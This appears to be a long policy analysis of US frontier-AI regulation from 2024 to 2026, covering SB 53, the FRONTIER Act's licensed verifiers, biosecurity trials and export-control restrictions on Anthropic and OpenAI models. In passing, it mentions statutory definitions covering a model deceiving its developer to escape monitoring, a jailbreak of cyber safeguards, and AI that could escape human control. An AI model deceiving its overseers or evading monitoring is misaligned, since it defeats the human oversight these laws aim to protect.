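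The Biden administration used the AI race with China mainly to justify chip controls, and the Trump administration mainly to justify deregulation. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, as reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's release of a strong Chinese model showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. Lobbyists had used the argument earlier, when Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

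Trump's officials did not all share the assumptions behind the documents. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, which was a reason to sell more chips abroad. This helps explain why an administration concerned with beating China approved the H200 sales. People who believed in the race therefore disagreed about whether to support export controls.

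It is also uncertain how far China is racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that its government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on AI risk, but the Chinese plans are public. They don't rule out a race, since the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a government might keep a military programme out of its published plans. Even without a race to AGI, an American official could reasonably want a lead in ordinary AI for its military and economic uses. The evidence is weakest for the claim most often used to rule out any delay, that China is close behind in a race to AGI that only one country can win.

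### How strong was the evidence of danger?

Supporters of licensing had relied heavily on the fear that a chatbot could help someone cause a pandemic. RAND's experiment, published in January 2024, was one of the first serious tests of that fear, and it found no significant benefit from a chatbot. Teams of three people had up to seven weeks to plan an attack, and experts scored the plans for feasibility. OpenAI ran a similar test that month with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

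These tests were small and covered only planning on paper with 2023 models. They gave critics good reason to doubt some licensing advocates' claims that existing chatbots were dangerous. They had less bearing on the argument of Anderljung and colleagues, which was about later models.

The evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons became more worrying in 2025. In April, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In June, RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that newer models could guide people through work that experts had assumed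 they could learn only by doing it.

A randomised laboratory trial has since tested that claim. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from DNA. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. On the main measure, completing the core tasks, 5.2 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five).

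With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. A trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the true success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In one of the four, growing cells, 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

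The trial is the best evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It also shows that a high score on a written test, such as o3's, does not translate directly into laboratory skill. It does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, and it did not test the more capable models released since.

Senators were proposing licences in 2023, when the evidence was no stronger than in 2024, and support did not recover when the evidence improved during 2025. Weak evidence is therefore not a good explanation for the fall in support. The trial appeared too late to have affected the decisions of 2024 and 2025. The early results may have made licensing harder to defend once the alarm over ChatGPT had faded. To answer the charge that regulation would help China, a senator had to point to a danger serious enough to justify regulating anyway,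 and in 2024 the published experiments did not show one. The much stronger evidence of 2026 concerned cyberattacks.

### What the White House heard and what it adopted

In February 2025 the White House asked the public to suggest policies for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. By then the leading developers were no longer asking for licences. OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the government in return for relief from state laws. In its submission, OpenAI referred to China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and used the rivalry to support requests on subjects ranging from data centres to copyright. Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for security risks and for tighter chip controls.

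Think tanks and advocacy groups were more divided. According to Thierer, R Street asked for flexible standards instead of rigid rules, policies that regulate what AI systems do rather than what goes into them, and separate treatment of each industry. The second principle ruled out most licensing proposals, because a threshold of 10^26 operations regulates an input. The Future of Life Institute, which had supported licensing in 2023, wanted a moratorium on developing AI that could escape human control.

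The White House published the plan on 23 July, three weeks after the Senate removed the state-law moratorium. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI.

| Request in the consultation | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
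| Speed up permits and power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Adopted |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Anthropic | Gave the job to CAISI, working with developers |
| Add location checks to exported chips | Institute for Progress | Recommended exploring them |
| Tighten chip controls | Anthropic | Proposed better enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
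| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | No recommendation |
| Halt development of AI that could escape control | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |

The plan therefore included several measures that people worried about AI risk had recommended. It called for research into how models reach their answers and how to control them, and for screening synthetic DNA orders. But it did not include any power to stop a developer. CAISI could test a model if the developer cooperated, but could not block the release of one that failed.

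The companies got much of what they wanted, though it is hard to say how much their submissions contributed. Before the consultation opened, Trump had promised deregulation and, in his first week in office, had told his staff to write a plan for American "dominance". The government had already signed model-testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The plan recommended nothing on copyright, which OpenAI had presented as essential to beating China, and this suggests that the White House was not just copying industry's requests.

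### Grades for the three explanations

Thierer probably influenced the House moratorium on state AI laws, which failed. Nobody has shown that free-market reports turned Congress against licensing or supplied any particular part of the Action Plan. Ball's role in writing the plan while he worked at the White House is documented, but the influence of his earlier essays is not.

Vance, Guthrie and Cruz cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Cruz said that putting the government in charge of AI innovation would almost ensure that America lost. Their statements are better evidence of the reasons they gave than of what persuaded them. None of the four documents has been shown to have reduced support for licensing. Vance read *AI 2027*, but there is no record that it changed a policy. The commission's Manhattan Project proposal has not become law, and the chip-tracking idea in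 *Superintelligence Strategy* was already circulating before the paper was published.

RAND's and OpenAI's experiments found little evidence of danger, which weakened a leading argument for licensing when its supporters were already losing influence. Neither experiment has been shown to have changed any official's position on licensing.

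## How did published safety plans and outside audits get into law?

While licences were losing support in Washington, California was looking for a frontier AI law that Governor Newsom would sign. He had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, though it did not require a licence. The attorney general could have sued a company whose carelessness led to such harm. Newsom objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for a better approach.

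The experts recommended disclosure, which California adopted in 2025. A year later, members of Congress proposed having government-licensed private inspectors also judge whether developers' safety plans were good enough.

### The California report and SB 53

Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June, without taking a position on any bill.

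The report argued that developers see their models' test results and failures long before anyone else does, so a legislature that writes detailed safety standards has to guess which ones will work. If it waits for proof of harm, it may act too late. Requiring companies to disclose what they know costs less than making them ask permission, and it produces evidence that later laws can use. As a warning, the report cited the tobacco industry, which publicly denied the danger of smoking even though its own research had linked smoking to disease.

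Because companies may also conceal things in their disclosures, the experts recommended ways to check them: outside assessments, legal protection for researchers who test models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added the disclosure rules, which his office said he had based on the working group's recommendations. The law includes a legislative finding that the group had recommended "sound principles" for AI policy.

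| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Disclosure of training data and effects on users | No such requirement |
| Assessment by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers | Developers say how far they used outside assessors, but need not use any |
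| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on severe risks |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Reports to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Thresholds that do not rely on generic company size | A threshold of 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies that earn more than $500 million a year |

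SB 53 is therefore weaker on outside checks than the report. Wiener's July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement before the final vote. The law also kept the compute threshold, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated models based on their size.

The idea of safety frameworks predates the report. SB 1047 would have required something similar, and 16 AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. The report helped to justify making publication compulsory without requiring a licence or creating a new basis for lawsuits.

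New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. When Governor Hochul signed it that December, she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law, and her office said the law built on California's framework. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the three state laws as closely related.

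Much of the wording reappears in the federal bill. Like California's law, the bill defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the bill counts any theft of model weights, while California counts a theft only if someone is hurt. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and both start when a developer has grounds for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

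### Models or companies?

The state laws use a model's training computation to decide which developers they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that this is the wrong test. They would apply the law to any company that spent enough on AI research, whatever models it made.

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as SB 1047 was failing. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it performed better when given more computation for this reasoning after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule based on training computation would have missed it.

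Training computation is also hard to define. Developers now use one model to generate training data for another, so a regulator must decide whether to count the computation that produced the data. When a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the regulator must also decide whether to count the repeated work. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and developers would have a reason to design their training to avoid the rules.

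Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal the method behind its next system, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety tests. It might own one model that can act on its own and another with knowledge of dangerous pathogens, each fairly safe until someone connects them. Banks are a useful comparison. Their supervisors look at the whole institution because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

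They were just as critical of regulating particular uses of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would have decided who saw the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover a developer that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in a calendar year. A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related firms as one, and few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no good answer to the objection that, if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many of those models' makers would fall far below any spending threshold.

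Several later laws and proposals use money as a test, but all of them keep a test of model size as well.

| Law or proposal | Test of computation | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025 | None in their sample text | More than $1 billion a year on AI research |
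| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year in revenue, for the stricter duties |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Very large models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, for the stricter duties |

The idea of sparing small companies was already familiar when the paper came out. New York's legislature had used a spending test, and SB 1047 had covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Tests based on total research spending were less common. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's test as using the same annual figure as Ball and Ramakrishnan, $1 billion, though anyone might choose such a round number.

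The FRONTIER Act's duties are closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's thinking than its thresholds are. The duties cover a company's security, its internal governance and its private use of its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called this kind of mixture, in which a model triggers rules for the whole company, a sensible intermediate step.

### Regulators that compete for customers

After a developer publishes a safety plan, someone still has to judge whether it is any good. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed giving that work to private companies. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. AI developers would have to hire one but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better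 methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed.

Clark and Hadfield thought that officials lacked the expertise and speed to regulate AI, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. If regulators compete, however, a developer may choose the most lenient one. To counter this, they proposed that the government check results as well as paperwork.

That works when failures are common enough to count. A government can compare two inspectors of driverless cars by the crashes per million miles among the cars each approved. But if the aim is to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, a good inspector and a careless one may both have perfect records until one of them fails. The government then has to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to get from them.

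Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored a bill based on the idea, California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2025. The original bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that chose to take part could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued them over an injury. In his paper on private governance that spring, Ball proposed similar legal protection for certified developers.

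The defence gave companies a reason to volunteer, but it would have limited injured people's power to sue. If a lenient certifier approved a dangerous model, people injured by the model might then have a weaker case against the company. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, after Fathom's approach had reached Congress.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the draft's subjects, which include frontier AI, cybersecurity, preemption, the workforce, free speech and international cooperation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors took some of the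 draft's text from older bipartisan bills, including one to give CAISI a basis in statute.

The frontier rules in the GAAIA discussion draft combined state law with Fathom's model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. Her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* also defines independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would do the checking.

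In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. This proposal had already brought Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors then divided the draft so that each committee could handle its own part. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package.

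The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and the House referred primarily to its Energy and Commerce Committee. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributes the changes to seven weeks of comments from interested groups. In a later statement, the office credited critics with much of the improvement and said one of them, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, had since come to support the bill.

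### Three classes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into classes, first by the size of their models and then by money. Each class would also have the duties of the classes listed before it.

| Class | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
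| Large frontier developer | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization |

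The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the framework and the company's conduct were adequate. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year and still fail the verification organization's assessment.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if someone built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, only Congress could extend the law to it.

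### How a verification organization would work

To get a licence, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep up with new technology and how it would prescribe remedies. The under secretary would have to find that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for clients. They would have to give the verifier access to their staff, systems and uncensored records. The verifier would decide whether the company was achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,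 or more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the standard weighs benefits against risks, a model with enormous expected benefits could pass with a higher risk of catastrophe than a less useful one.

The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it reported on 1 June that a company's defences against theft were too weak, the company would have until 15 June to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By 1 July the company would have to send the government its framework, the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish the report with sensitive passages removed. If the verifier concluded that new information made an earlier finding wrong, it would have to report again within seven days.

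None of this stops a company from releasing a model. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that refuse access or miss a report. It sets no specific fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some remedies compulsory.

If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

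Anthropic's draft bill has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first. Anthropic published its framework in June and reports of its draft bill emerged in October, so the company and the Act's drafters may have borrowed from each other.

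### Is the checking strong enough?

Under SB 53, developers largely set their own standards. A company breaks the law by ignoring its safety framework, but not by writing a weak one. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since the state could fine it for breaking any specific commitment. Supporters of disclosure reply that publication lets customers, journalists and legislators compare the plans, and that a vague plan is embarrassing, but embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company under pressure to release a model before its rivals. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better by adding government minimums and an outside judgement of whether the plan is adequate.

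Those judgements need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's similar proposal for a federal framework and objects that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Fathom (2026) argues that this is a reason to license competing verifiers instead of writing one method into law, because verifiers can improve their tests without waiting for Congress. But someone still has to decide at the start which applicants' tests are good enough. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office responsible for that decision in a single line of its definitions.

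The verifiers would also depend financially on the companies they assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and not all of them would count as very large under the bill. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage securities and collected fees from the banks that issued them.

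Obernolte and Trahan tried to limit this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the government could order a new assessment to check their findings. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses in writing. Congress's auditors would review the market's independence each year.

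The bill gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without immunity, few firms might accept the work, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes one of the usual penalties for careless auditing and leaves the licensing office to discipline verifiers. The arrangement looks stronger than the one that failed in 2008, if the office has enough staff to question a verifier's report and is willing to close one of the few verifiers available.

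Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation.

### Preemption and Trahan's revision

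The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft. States could not place new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. But the sponsors' summary gives no expiry date, so the ban could last much longer than the three-year version.

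Its main targets were the laws of California, New York and Illinois, from which much of the bill had come. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument about AI laws in general but a weak one here, since no small business trains a model with 10^26 operations and spends a billion dollars on AI.

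Schruers's association has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's own economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is little help in judging the cost of three similar laws for the largest developers.

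Critics of preemption worry about timing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and longer to hire a verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another forum essay, raises the worse possibility that a court might strike down the disclosure rules, for example as a violation of free speech, but leave the ban on state laws standing, because the bill does not make the ban depend on those rules. The essay proposes adding one sentence that would.

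At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which make up most of what the FRONTIER Act covers. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

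Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. On 19 November, the same day three other House members released their SAFE AI outline, she published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. California could then require developers to report an incident within two days even if federal law allowed three, whereas the July version would override California's deadline. Companies would have to follow whichever rule was stricter, which would leave the patchwork of state rules that Obernolte wanted to prevent.

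Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Politico also reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by late November. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

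### Grades for each idea

Wiener's office said that he based SB 53's disclosure rules on the California report, and the legislature cited the report in the law. The report's documented influence covers the decision to rely on disclosure and incident reports, but not the revenue test, which goes against the report's advice, or the idea of a safety framework, which companies and SB 1047 had already introduced.

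State laws have a documented influence on the federal disclosure rules. Trahan's office said the June draft would turn those state laws into national standards. The California report therefore influenced the FRONTIER Act indirectly, through SB 53.

No one has shown that Ball and Ramakrishnan influenced any of the tests based on money. Legislators had used such tests before their paper appeared, and the later tests all kept computation, which the two preferred to drop. They thanked Cuéllar for his comments, but by then he had finished his own report for Newsom.

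Fathom sponsored SB 813, so its influence on that bill is documented. Fathom probably also influenced the verification provisions of the FRONTIER Act. Few others were proposing competing private verifiers with government licences, and Fathom had been promoting them to legislators for more than a year. The Act's grounds for revoking a licence also closely follow the early text of SB 813: a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, lost independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. Fathom's statement that it "developed and championed" the model is too general to raise the grade.

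Clark and Hadfield published the idea years before Fathom existed, and the structure of the FRONTIER Act recognisably matches their proposal. No one has shown that they directly influenced either law.

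## Did reports bring licensing back in 2026?

Obernolte and Trahan wanted outsiders to check frontier models, but their bill would not require developers to get permission before releasing them. In June 2026, while Congress was studying their first draft, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Critics called this de facto licensing. By December, members of Congress had introduced several proposals to require approval by law.

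### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and withheld it from general release. Within a month the White House was considering whether to inspect such models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a plan, reported by the New York Times on 4 May, for officials and company executives to design a review together. One option put the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge. A model could still have been released after a bad result. Hatheway doubted that a review without consequences, designed partly by the companies under review, would provide meaningful oversight.

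Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary review. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) summarises it as a 30-day check of a model's cyber abilities before release, with a framework due by 1 August. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, covered only one section and left the Commerce Department's existing powers under other laws intact.

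On 12 June, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing a possible jailbreak of the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found the jailbreak and told officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal headline that attributes the crackdown to talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive. Commerce reversed the ban on Fable within three weeks. According to Sexton, the administration never explained its decision or what had made the model safe.

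OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials towards a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". In early August officials reportedly finished the framework Trump's order called for, but they did not publish it.

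### How an export ban can control a release

American export law covers more than shipments abroad. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, explained the rules in a July 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Software and data can count as controlled items, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS can also notify a single company in writing that a particular action needs a licence, without first making a rule for the whole industry.

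Suppose a company launches a model to ten million people, and the next day BIS bars foreign nationals from using it. The company can check every user's nationality, which takes time, or switch the model off. If it switches the model off, Americans also lose access until BIS lifts the ban or the company finishes its checks. BIS has then decided when an American company can sell to American customers, as it would under a release licence.

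Export law is a crude way to license models. A licensing law would normally set out what a developer had to prove, how long officials could take and where the developer could appeal. Export regulations also generally do not apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to use, so they miss the models that are hardest to recall. BIS could control Fable because Anthropic was able to switch it off, but it would have had much less control over a model whose weights were already online.

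Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June directive the first American export control on an AI model. That is true only if we count just the controls on general-purpose models that took effect. Biden's January 2025 rule included a control on model weights, but Commerce abandoned it before companies had to comply. By 2024 the government was also restricting exports of a narrow kind of AI software for analysing drone imagery.

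### Voluntary in name only?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's actions amount to de facto licensing, which works like licensing but isn't created by law. In his view, the administration had taken over decisions about what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when its developer could release it to the public. He discounts OpenAI's consent because OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market.

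The administration describes its programme as voluntary. Its order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the administration cited a specific security flaw as the reason for the June directive. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Trump kept rejecting calls for more rules afterwards and described September's voluntary safety agreement with AI companies as "morally binding".

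The administration had announced no rule requiring approval, so this was not model licensing in the strict sense. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could have legally refused the request. But refusing would have been risky so soon after the action against Anthropic, and in practice the launch of GPT-5.6 went much like a licensed release. This is the only known case of the government asking a company to hold back a model and then clearing it, so it is weak evidence for Conner's broader claim that the administration was individually approving the latest models. The unpublished framework might settle the question.

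The secrecy worries Conner as much as the power. He imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. Suspicion of unequal treatment was reasonable, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

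Sexton also suspects unequal treatment because Commerce took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable. He bases this judgment on a comparison of how well the two models write software, which is weak evidence that their safeguards were equally easy to defeat.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare on 1 July, objected that foreign governments and businesses had learned from the directive not to depend on American AI. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published one a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both releases as responses to the directive. But training a frontier model takes much longer than a day or two, so the directive can have affected only the timing and marketing of the releases.

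They have better evidence that customers had alternatives. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They also argue that the ban locked most of the leading companies' engineers out of their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. But that figure includes people who have become American citizens, so the share locked out must be lower.

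They proposed instead to leave American models open to foreign customers and regulate developers at home. In response to the usual objection that regulation would let China win, they said that China already requires a security assessment before any public release, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that review before release need not stop an industry, but it doesn't show how long American officials would need to test a model for dangerous abilities.

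### Which papers came before the decisions?

The Institute for Law & AI's memo arguably came closest to anticipating the June directive. It surveyed what the government could do about frontier models without a new law, and concluded that existing powers could not support a complete licensing system. But it ranked export controls second among the available powers, after the Defense Production Act, and predicted that the government would soon use export controls in new ways. It also suggested that companies could cooperate under agreements approved by the president, in a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". That phrase would fit Conner's description of the August framework, although nobody outside the government knows its legal basis.

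Still, the memo explained BIS's own regulations. The bureau's lawyers already knew that access by a foreign national could count as an export, and the bureau had written a control on model weights in January 2025. BIS did not need an outside memo to find the power it used in June. There is no evidence that any official used the memo.

CSIS published its paper on licensing on 18 May, while the White House was still deciding what to put in the order. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Licensing Comes Full Circle* (2026) summarises the paper as arguing that copying drug approval would not be enough because AI models keep changing, and that a licensing system would need rigorous tests before release and continued oversight and enforcement afterwards. The paper came two weeks after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering reviews, so it cannot have started the discussion. It does not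 appear to have changed the outcome much either, since Trump's order contained a voluntary review and disclaimed licensing.

| Paper | Date | Decision it discusses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI | July 2024 | Possible uses of existing powers | 23 months before the June directive |
| CSIS | 18 May 2026 | The planned executive order | 15 days before Trump signed it |
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | 1 July 2026 | The June directive | 19 days after it |
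| Center for American Progress | August 2026 | The directive, GPT-5.6 and the August framework | After all three |
| Sexton | 20 August 2026 | The directive and its reversal | After both |

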